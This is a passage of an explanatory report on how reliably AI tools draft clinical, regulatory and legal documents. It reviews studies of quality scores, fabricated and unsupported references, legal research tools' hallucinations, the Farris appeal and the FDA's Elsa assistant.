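Yan then had a model write programs to produce the tables and repair any programs that failed. About 70% worked within three to five rounds, meaning that they ran and produced a table that wasn't empty, even if they counted the wrong patients.

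### What a quality score leaves out

Most studies of drafting report an overall score, and how researchers calculate it can hide serious faults. Completeness is the easiest part of the score to inflate. *The Transparent and Credible AI for Clinical Protocols*, a poster abstract, reports a test in which four AI tools each wrote a protocol for an ovarian cancer trial from the same short prompt. The scoring followed ICH M11, an international guideline on what a protocol should contain. A tool built for clinical trials scored 4.3 out of 5, and three general-purpose models scored between 1.5 and 2.3. The real trial's human-written protocol scored 2.7.

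This doesn't mean the tool designed a better trial. The human protocol predates M11 by years, so it lacks some of the M11 headings. The tool produced 74 pages from a minimal prompt, and a section on dose justification raises a completeness score whether or not the dose is safe. The test covered only one trial, but it does suggest that general-purpose models leave out important sections when nobody tells them what to include, which a template can largely prevent.

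Average scores can hide a failure in one area. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tested AutoIND, a product that used GPT-4 Turbo to summarize animal and laboratory studies. Sponsors need such summaries when they apply to test a new drug in people. For two past applications by the drug company Takeda, the drafts scored 69.6% and 77.9% overall. Correctness was above 89% throughout, but for toxicology, the score for emphasizing important findings was 6.7% in one application and 37% in the other.

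The drafts were three to five times as long as an expert's, mostly because they described methods at length. Despite their length, none included an analysis of whether the animals received the intended dose where the rules on laboratory practice require one. Eser and colleagues had listed this omission in advance as an example of a critical error, but reported finding no critical errors. The drafts also had wrong values, such as an effect beginning after 11 hours instead of 7, and at least one increase where the source reported a decrease.

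AutoIND put the source reports into the model's prompts, so access to the right documents wasn't enough to produce a good summary. One assessor did the scoring, and the researchers came from Takeda and the company that makes AutoIND. Neither fact makes the criticisms less credible, since both companies had reason to prefer a better result. A newer model would probably get more of the values right. But deciding which finding a regulator needs to see first takes judgment, and the source reports don't always make it obvious.

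How AI tools compare with human writers depends heavily on who the human writers are. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* reports that human-written technical texts on eye medicine beat all six AI tools on accuracy, thoroughness and organization. OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, matched the human texts on references, with all 24 complete and accurate, but scored lower on the other three measures.

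Models can more easily outdo the documents that physicians write in everyday practice. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of consent texts for 70 patients in Beijing who were starting approved treatments for rheumatic disease, not entering trials. The patients' own doctors had written one set in the course of their work. DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote the other in June 2026 from the patients' records and a standard prompt, without any search. Three rheumatologists scored the texts without knowing who or what had written them.

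The model's texts had a median score of 60, against 50 for the doctors', and did better on risks, benefits and alternatives. But they were harder to read, scoring 7.87 against 7.10 on a scale of 1 to 8 where higher means more difficult. When other physicians checked each statement against the patient's record, they found hallucinations in 27.1% of the model's texts and none in the doctors'. These were mostly claims about the patient that the record didn't support. The two sets did not differ significantly in other inaccuracies or in omissions.

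Faithfulness to the source was only one of eight categories in the quality score, and better coverage in other categories outweighed it. A hospital choosing between the two sets by overall score would have picked the one with invented details about its patients.

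## Do the references exist, and do they support the text?

A reference helps a reviewer only if the source exists and supports the statement. Tools that take their references from a database of papers now seem to invent very few. They much more often cite real sources for statements those sources don't support.

### References from chatbots and from databases

General chatbots still invent references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o made up 35 of the 176 references (20%) in its literature reviews on mental health. The rate was 6% for depression, which has a large literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o gave a DOI, a permanent link to a publication, for 33 of the invented references. Of these, 21 worked but led to unrelated papers, so a working link doesn't prove that a reference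 is real. Software that checks references must also compare the title in the draft with the title in the publisher's record.

A newer model invented references less often but made many errors in their details. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 recommendations in orthopaedic guidelines. It invented 7.1% of its 2,736 references and got every detail right in only 49%. The most common error was a wrong PubMed number (37%), which can send a reviewer to a different paper.

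OpenEvidence, the medical search assistant, has a much better record. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 references the assistant gave in response to 150 standard prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. When *n* independent checks find no failures, the true failure rate is very likely below 3/*n*, which here is 0.06%. References in the same answer aren't fully independent, so the real limit is somewhat higher. Lotan and colleagues didn't test whether the references supported the answers.

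A model that invents few references can still give vague ones. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reports a small comparison in which reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40, but 34 only mentioned a guideline in general terms, so a reviewer would have had little to look up. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39.

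### Is a web address invented or just dead?

Web addresses are a weak point even for systems that search, because a model can write an address from memory instead of copying one from a page it has opened. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, by Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch at the University of Pennsylvania, measured how often this happens. They collected the addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions, and used software to request each page.

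If a request failed, the software searched for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed but has since gone offline. If the archive had no copy, the team counted the address as invented. The table shows half of the systems, all of which are now outdated.

| System | Addresses | Failed to open | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
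| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their web addresses, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But the agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. How an agent handles addresses seems to matter more than whether it does deep research.

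The archive had no copy of any failed address from the four GPT models with search, which suggests that they wrote those addresses without relying on a search result. It had copies of about two thirds of the failed addresses from OpenAI's agent, which had probably found real pages through an outdated search index. A fresher index would help with dead pages, but preventing invented addresses requires a rule that the system can cite only pages it has opened.

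The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved would count as invented. That would make the rates too high, although the paper describes them as lower bounds.

Medical questions were harder than most. In a second test covering 32 fields, 17.4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for healthcare and medicine failed to open, compared with 4.0% for mathematics. The healthcare failure rates were lower for GPT-5.1 (7.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (5.3%).

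Rao and colleagues released their check as a free tool called urlhealth and gave it to these three models for 435 questions. A model could test its addresses, replace the bad ones and test again. In the final answers, the share of addresses that the tool confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the addresses, many of them on sites that have paywalls or block automated visitors. When the team opened a sample of such addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share also applies here, it adds one or two percentage points to each model's failure rate. The tool also only helps if the model acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the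 addresses in its final answers were broken.

This test checked only whether the pages opened. A model may replace a dead link with a live page that supports the statement less well, so a team should check support again after any repair.

### Invented references in published papers

Even a real paper can contain invented references. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited at least one nonexistent publication. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and for papers from early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277.

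*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, describes how the review identified fabricated references. Software retrieved the PubMed or Crossref record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the paper. If they didn't match and further filters didn't explain the difference, the software searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it. They counted a real publication with the wrong identifier as an ordinary error.

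Out of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but one 2025 paper on a surgical technique contained 18 fabricated references among the 30 checked. The fakes named real researchers and matched the paper's narrow topic, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

About 91% of the references that the system flagged as fabricated really were. Practical Neurology notes that the team didn't estimate how many fakes the system missed, and that the audit couldn't determine why fabricated references had become more common. The spread of AI writing tools could explain the rise, but businesses that sell fraudulent papers may also have contributed.

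A retrieval system may find a recent review and copy a reference from it without opening the cited paper. The review passes an existence check even if the copied reference is fake. A drafting system should therefore cite only documents it has retrieved.

### SourceCheckup and the 30% figure

Checking whether a reference supports the text takes much more work than checking whether it exists. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, automated the check for support with a system called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Each model tested answered the questions and listed its sources. Software downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 split each answer into single statements and compared each statement with every source listed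 for that answer. A statement passed if at least one of those sources supported it.

| Model, January 2024 | Working addresses | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Bing search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

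The first two rows come close to comparing the same model with and without search, although the version with search needed a different prompt. Search nearly eliminated bad web addresses, but about 31% of the statements remained unsupported. The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

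Some of those statements probably had no source. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were of average length, at least 87% of the statements in the remaining answers were supported. A missing reference is much easier to spot than a misleading one, so the 30% figure somewhat overstates the hidden risk.

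GPT-4 was a reasonable judge. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, it agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. Since GPT-4 was partly grading its own answers, the team also tested it on 100 pairs from Claude 2.1, where agreement was 89%. Doctors then reviewed 110 statements that the judge had marked unsupported, all written by GPT-4 with search, and confirmed that 105 were unsupported. This review shows that the judge was usually right when it marked a statement unsupported, but not how many unsupported statements it missed.

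GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. A single page could often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions were more open and needed several sources. Choosing endpoints for a protocol is more like answering the Reddit questions in this respect.

A statement can also be false even when its source supports it. SourceCheckup tests only for this support, which an outdated or unsuitable source can still provide. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's suitability as a separate question, which depends on its study design, date, population and authority.

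### Working links, unsupported statements

Deep research agents cite far more sources than the chatbots in SourceCheckup's test. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the US arm of PwC had 14 models search the web and write reports with references. Software paired each sentence with its references and tested whether the links worked. A model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts. The table shows eight of the models.

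| Model | Links worked | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

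For all 11 commercial models, links worked at least 94% of the time and the cited pages were on the right topic at least 80% of the time. The pages supported the text between 39% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who clicks a few links and skims the pages would therefore think the reports are better supported than they are.

Newer models didn't consistently do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored seven points above Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 came second. This suggests that the score depends partly on how a model places its references, not just on how well it reads. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which are newer than any in this test, may well do better, but these results are a reason to test that rather than assume it.

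The paper describes 130 questions, but every success rate it reports is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model probably answered only about 30.

Several features of the method lower the scores. When a reference comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences that lack one. Models often cite once for a whole paragraph, but sometimes the reference applies only to the last sentence. The judge also fails statements whose facts are absent from the page or uncertain, not only those the page contradicts. A score of 48% therefore doesn't mean half the statements are false.

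The length of the source text could matter even more. For the topic test, the software gave the judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't specify whether the support test had the same limit. If it did, the judge would treat a deadline on page 12 of a guidance document as absent, and the scores for long sources would be much too low.

### How much can the judge's mistakes change the score?

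Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. A later study from the same group, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how well such judges perform. Its test has 624 statement-source pairs, with deliberate errors in about 60% of the original claims. Six models labeled the pairs, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements.

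Eight judges then scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1 for support, which combines the share of accepted statements that were supported with the share of supported statements that the judge accepted. Kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18% of the statements supported, so judges may do better on ordinary reports. But some judges were too lenient and others too strict, even with similar F1 scores, and this can change a reported rate of support considerably.

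If the true share of supported statements is *s*, the judge wrongly rejects a share *r* of those and wrongly accepts a share *w* of the rest, the measured share is

measured = s · (1 − r) + (1 − s) · w

Suppose 60% of statements have support, and a strict judge wrongly rejects 20% of those and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The measured share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, ten points too low. With a lenient judge that wrongly rejects 5% and wrongly accepts 20%, the measured share for the same text would be 65%. Small differences between models in the table above are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though the gap between 77% and 39% is too large for such errors to explain easily, if the judge's error rates were similar for both models.

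### Does more searching make references worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows the share of references that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarizes this as a drop of about 42%, but that average obscures a large difference between the models, since GPT-5.4 fell 62 points and Claude fell 22. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop occurred between two and ten calls, while Claude declined gradually and then leveled off. For both models, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic at every depth, so a check of links and topics would have missed the decline.

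Onweller and colleagues suggest that models get overloaded when they have to combine facts from many pages. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' work on tracing errors, in which agents made far more mistakes when combining several documents than when handling one at a time.

But the counting method may also contribute to the decline. An agent that searches longer has more sources to attach to each sentence, and the test requires each source to support the sentence on its own. The paper doesn't give the number of references behind each percentage, and a report written after two tool calls probably has few. The decline is consistent enough to take seriously, especially for Claude, but its size is uncertain.

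Citing more references doesn't make the addresses more reliable either. Among the ten systems that Rao and colleagues compared, Google's deep research agent cited the most addresses per question (113) and had the highest rate of invented ones.

### Why do other tests report higher accuracy?

According to Rao and colleagues, 78–94% of references are accurate on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test of research agents. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this benchmark, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The benchmark assumes that cited pages can be retrieved. But even if 13% of addresses were invented and the benchmark ignored them, counting them as failures would lower a score of 90% only to 78%.

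Counting rules probably explain much of the rest. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measures citation recall by taking all of a statement's references together. It measures citation precision as the share of references that support at least part of the statement they are attached to.

Suppose a draft contains two sentences: "Patients take the drug once a day. In the main trial, 42% reached remission and 9% dropped out." References A and B follow the second sentence. Reference A gives the remission rate, and reference B gives the dosing schedule and the dropout rate. Everything in the draft is true and appears in one of the references.

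| Method | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup | Each of the three facts against any source in the answer | 3 of 3 supported |
| Citation recall in MedCite | Each sentence against its own references together; the first sentence has none | 1 of 2 supported |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | Each sentence against A and B separately | 1 of 4 supported |

The last method fails A for the first sentence because A doesn't give the dosing schedule. A strict judge also fails both references for the second sentence, because each contains only half of it. The same accurate text scores 100%, 50% or 25%.

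For a regulated document, the strictest count has some merit. A reviewer who opens source A to check the dropout rate won't find it and has to open source B as well. Giving each fact its own sentence, followed by the reference that supports it, would fix this and give the draft a perfect score under all three methods.

### What improves support?

MedCite tests several ways of choosing references for answers to biomedical questions. When GPT-4o cited from memory, its references were well formatted, but all dated from before 2018. MedCite then had models write answers from memory and searched PubMed for three papers to attach to each statement. GPT-4o's answers reached a citation recall of 79.7% and a precision of 81.0%, compared with 60.9% and 53.9% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

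A reference added after the text was written had no influence on it. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that this may be true of up to 57% of references, even in the output of retrieval systems. Such a reference can still be correct, but the model wrote the draft from memory, so any requirement it failed to recall would be missing from the regulated document.

MedCite retrieves papers before the model writes, then searches again for each finished statement. The paper reports gains over existing methods of up to 47% in recall and 32% in precision, though the typical gain is smaller. In a separate check, doctors' judgments of whether the cited papers supported the statements agreed well with the automatic ones.

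References to an exact passage make checking much easier, because a person or a judge can compare the statement with a few sentences instead of a whole document. They also avoid the need to cut off long pages. Anthropic's API can return the character position of each cited passage in the source. Rao and colleagues describe two earlier research systems that cite exact passages. GopherCite, from 2022, gave word-for-word quotes, and 80% of its answers to one set of questions were plausible and supported. LongCite trained a model with 8 billion parameters to cite individual sentences, and it scored 72.0 on a combined measure of citation quality, ahead of GPT-4o at 65.6. Both systems also had special training, so their scores don't show how much the exact passages contributed.

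Another approach is to split a draft into single facts and check each one against the source documents. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports that this improved answers most for smaller models, which could help a company that has to run a model on its own computers. The paper also cites a randomized study in which clinicians trusted recommendations more when they were split into separate claims linked to the guidelines. The added trust is useful only if the linked guidelines support the claims, so it is still necessary to measure whether they do.

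Automatic checking needn't be expensive. In the test by Leung and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for support, 0.750, but it cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.710. The difference in scores could be due to chance. A team can therefore afford to check every reference in a protocol with a cheap model, provided it first measures the model's errors on a sample of its own documents. False alarms from an overly strict model waste reviewers' time, and an overly lenient model misses unsupported statements.

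Teams can also limit how much material an agent has to combine at once. An agent could search widely for relevant documents, then write each section from only the few passages relevant to that section. This would keep the benefit of a broad search while avoiding the conditions in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worst. Onweller and colleagues similarly recommend that developers prioritize understanding each source better over covering more sources.

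## What does legal research show about the same method?

Legal research is a useful comparison because lawyers also rely on sources that differ in authority and go out of date. A supreme court's ruling binds the courts below it, while a ruling from another state may carry little weight. Overturned rulings stay in the database, much as superseded guidance does. Lawyers sign what they file and have a duty to check their citations. They have searched curated online databases since the 1970s, and the two main US suppliers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), run services that flag cases that are no longer good law. The suppliers' AI products therefore started with unusually well-kept sources.

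LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

### A test with 202 questions

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports how researchers at Stanford and Yale independently tested these claims. They registered their questions publicly in March 2024, before the main test, so they couldn't choose questions afterwards that made the products look bad.

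| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one federal circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by blocking sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

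An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false, or if it cited a source that didn't support the statement or didn't apply. An answer that cited a real case could therefore still be a hallucination. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case with a working link, but another judge wrote the opinion. Refusals and correct answers without references counted as incomplete.

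The team graded the answers by hand. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, rescored 48 of them and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time (kappa 0.77).

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

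All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 Turbo, which had no search and hallucinated in 43% of its answers, but this was partly because they gave fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

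This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, but its exact version and instructions are secret. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have caused more errors.

Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to be wrong. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's 21% error rate would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's average length, so length could explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

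### What went wrong

The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could infer the likely causes of each hallucination, though they couldn't see which passages the model received. A single hallucination could have several causes. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a product's hallucinations.

| Cause | Example | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
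| Wrong source retrieved | A question about the "moral wrong doctrine" led to a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source doesn't apply (wrong place, date or statute) | An answer presented a rule on searching cars as current and cited the case that had overturned it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Misread reasoning | An answer attributed to a court a policy that the passage described as the defendant's | 28% | 61% | 49% |
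| Agreeing with the user's mistake | – | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In the FDA's test on its own guidance, most failures began in the search, and *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) reports the same for legal systems. Westlaw's tool is an exception, because it often retrieved relevant cases and then misread them. Court opinions are easy to misread because they describe each side's arguments and the lower court's reasoning before reaching a decision. Several of Westlaw's answers stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

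Filtering out overturned cases doesn't solve the date problem either. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by describing a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was still valid, but the answer came from that case's discussion of an older case that had been overturned.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case with a warning flag. If so, this safeguard leaves the outdated rule in the text but removes the citation that would have alerted a reader.

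The products were most accurate on questions with false premises, partly because a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that no relevant source could be found.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research tool. Practical Law is a collection of how-to guides and checklists. In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objects that it designed the product to decline questions outside that collection. This is a fair defense of the product's many refusals, but not of its false answers.

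Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told the legal technology site LawNext that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The two sides disagree on whether the company granted access shortly before or after publication. The researchers then tested the tool Thomson Reuters had recommended, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the one they had tested first.

Thomson Reuters replied to the new results by reporting about 90% accuracy in its own tests and suggesting that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues agree that they chose hard questions and don't present their rates as typical of everyday use, so both sets of figures could be right. But the company didn't include its questions or grades in the reply, so outsiders can't check the 90%.

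LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations and that it had released an improved version after the tests. It also said that "linked" citations are ones a user can open, which is a much narrower claim than saying the answer is correct. Thomson Reuters' "nearly zero" claim was similarly narrow, because the executive explained that the company rarely saw made-up cases or statutes. LexisNexis nevertheless used the first version of the study in its marketing, under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

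### Have newer tools done better?

Later tests used different questions and mostly different products, so they can't show how much any one tool has improved.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports a test from July 2025 in which ChatGPT and three legal AI products answered 200 US research questions. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 74–78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

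ChatGPT, which could search the open web, was as accurate as the legal products, at 80%. The legal products scored six points higher on source quality, so their databases seem to have improved the references more than the answers. ChatGPT cited better sources only on questions that needed the latest information. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average.

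Neither Westlaw nor Lexis+ AI took part. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, which could make the published results look better than the market as a whole. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw and Lexis+ AI on a different task, comparing laws across US states. Both companies sell tools that do this for all 50 states. The team asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people collect benefits while starting a business, and used the US Department of Labor's survey of state laws as the answer key. STARA is the research group's own system.

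| Tool | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best ordinary RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool returned "yes" far too often, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. Westlaw limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from theirs. Half of the 24 Lexis+ AI answers they compared changed when they asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

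STARA adds the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent sections to each legal provision before a model judges it. This context probably explains much of its lead, but its developers ran the test themselves.

The answer key was incomplete. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real provisions that the department's attorneys had missed in their six-month survey. Correcting for these raises STARA's accuracy to 92%. The team didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, but a check of three questions suggests that the correction would help them less. Only 10% of Westlaw's apparent false positives on those questions were right, compared with 77% of STARA's.

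Many of STARA's remaining errors came from expired rules that are still printed in current law. For example, it reported a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000.

Newer models still make errors even when they can draw on the text of the law. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems on the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. The best system combined GPT-5 with keyword search. Only 1.5% of its claims about data protection were unsupported or contradicted, but its answers averaged 18 claims, so one answer in five contained at least one such claim. Its answers on the civil code were shorter, and one in twelve contained such a claim. The better search method depended on the model. Replacing keyword search with embedding search made faulty answers more common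 for GPT-5 and less common for GPT-4 on both laws.

When Das and colleagues used questions written by legal experts, the ones with false premises caused many hallucinations. That makes the good results on false-premise questions in the 2024 test less reassuring.

Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark, CoCoBench, with hundreds of tasks written by attorneys (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The benchmark may help the company improve its products, but it can't replace an independent test of them.

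### United States v. Farris

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with errors from a newer Westlaw product, Thomson Reuters' AI platform CoCounsel. John Farris was appealing a longer sentence for having a leading role in a drug-trafficking crime. The judges became suspicious of his lawyer's main brief partly because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

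The judges questioned three quotations in the brief. The authorities cited for them were real, but none contained the quoted words. The brief also misrepresented two earlier decisions. It said the court had reversed a longer sentence in one case, when the court had upheld it. In the other, the court had ruled for the defendant on how to count the people involved, which had no bearing on Farris's appeal.

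The lawyer said that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours, but admitted that he hadn't checked it properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It cited Magesh and colleagues when it warned that even tools from trusted suppliers can be inaccurate.

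The opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw's database when it wrote the draft, so the case can't show that retrieval failed. One brief also can't show how often such errors occur. Software could have caught all three quotations by searching the cited documents for the exact words, but it would have taken a reader to notice that the brief stated the opposite of what a court had decided.

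### What applies to trial documents

The legal error rates don't apply to trial documents, but several of the same failures probably occur there. A current journal article can describe a withdrawn guideline, just as a valid court opinion can describe an overturned case. A guidance document in force can contain a transitional rule that has expired. Labels on whole documents won't catch either problem, so important rules need their own dates. When a paper is retracted, a team should remove its text from the index, because its claims could still appear in the draft if only the reference is hidden.

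Models may also confuse whose view a document is presenting. Guidance mostly presents one agency's view, but an FDA review of a new drug can set out the company's position alongside the agency's assessment. A draft that attributed the company's claim to the FDA would make the same mistake as Westlaw's tool.

Law has citation services that track how later cases treat earlier ones, while regulatory teams may have to maintain such links themselves. But legal research is harder in that a question may have no settled answer, whereas most of a registry entry comes from a single protocol. Drafting a registry entry is therefore more like summarizing a document, a task on which legal AI tools have done well. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that CoCounsel beat lawyers on all four tasks it entered in an earlier Vals AI study and got the study's top score for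 summarizing documents.

The judges in *Farris* could look up every case the brief cited. An ethics board may not have the unpublished safety data behind a consent form, so it is less likely to catch a false statement about that data.

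## What must people still check, and who answers for the text?

The judges in *Farris* held a lawyer responsible for errors in a brief that an AI product had drafted, and the FDA similarly holds drug companies responsible. The agency also relies on its own staff to catch errors made by its internal assistant, Elsa. Both arrangements assume that people have time to check a model's text and will notice its errors, but there is little evidence that they do.

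### Elsa and the claim that it can't hallucinate

The FDA launched Elsa on June 2, 2025, to help its staff read, write and summarize. The agency said it was already using the tool to speed up reviews of trial protocols. Elsa gave employees access to internal documents and could summarize adverse events, compare drug labels and write code.

The first version of Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude. An official told RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, that the model's public data ended in April 2024. When staff asked who led the agency, Elsa named a former commissioner. The post of chief counsel was vacant, but Elsa named someone who had left it in 2021. The cutoff explains the first mistake but not the second, because the counsel had left more than two years before it.

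Later that June, Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told an industry meeting that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reports that he then limited the claim to cases where Elsa searches a document library and has to give citations, and said that without a library it could hallucinate like any other model.

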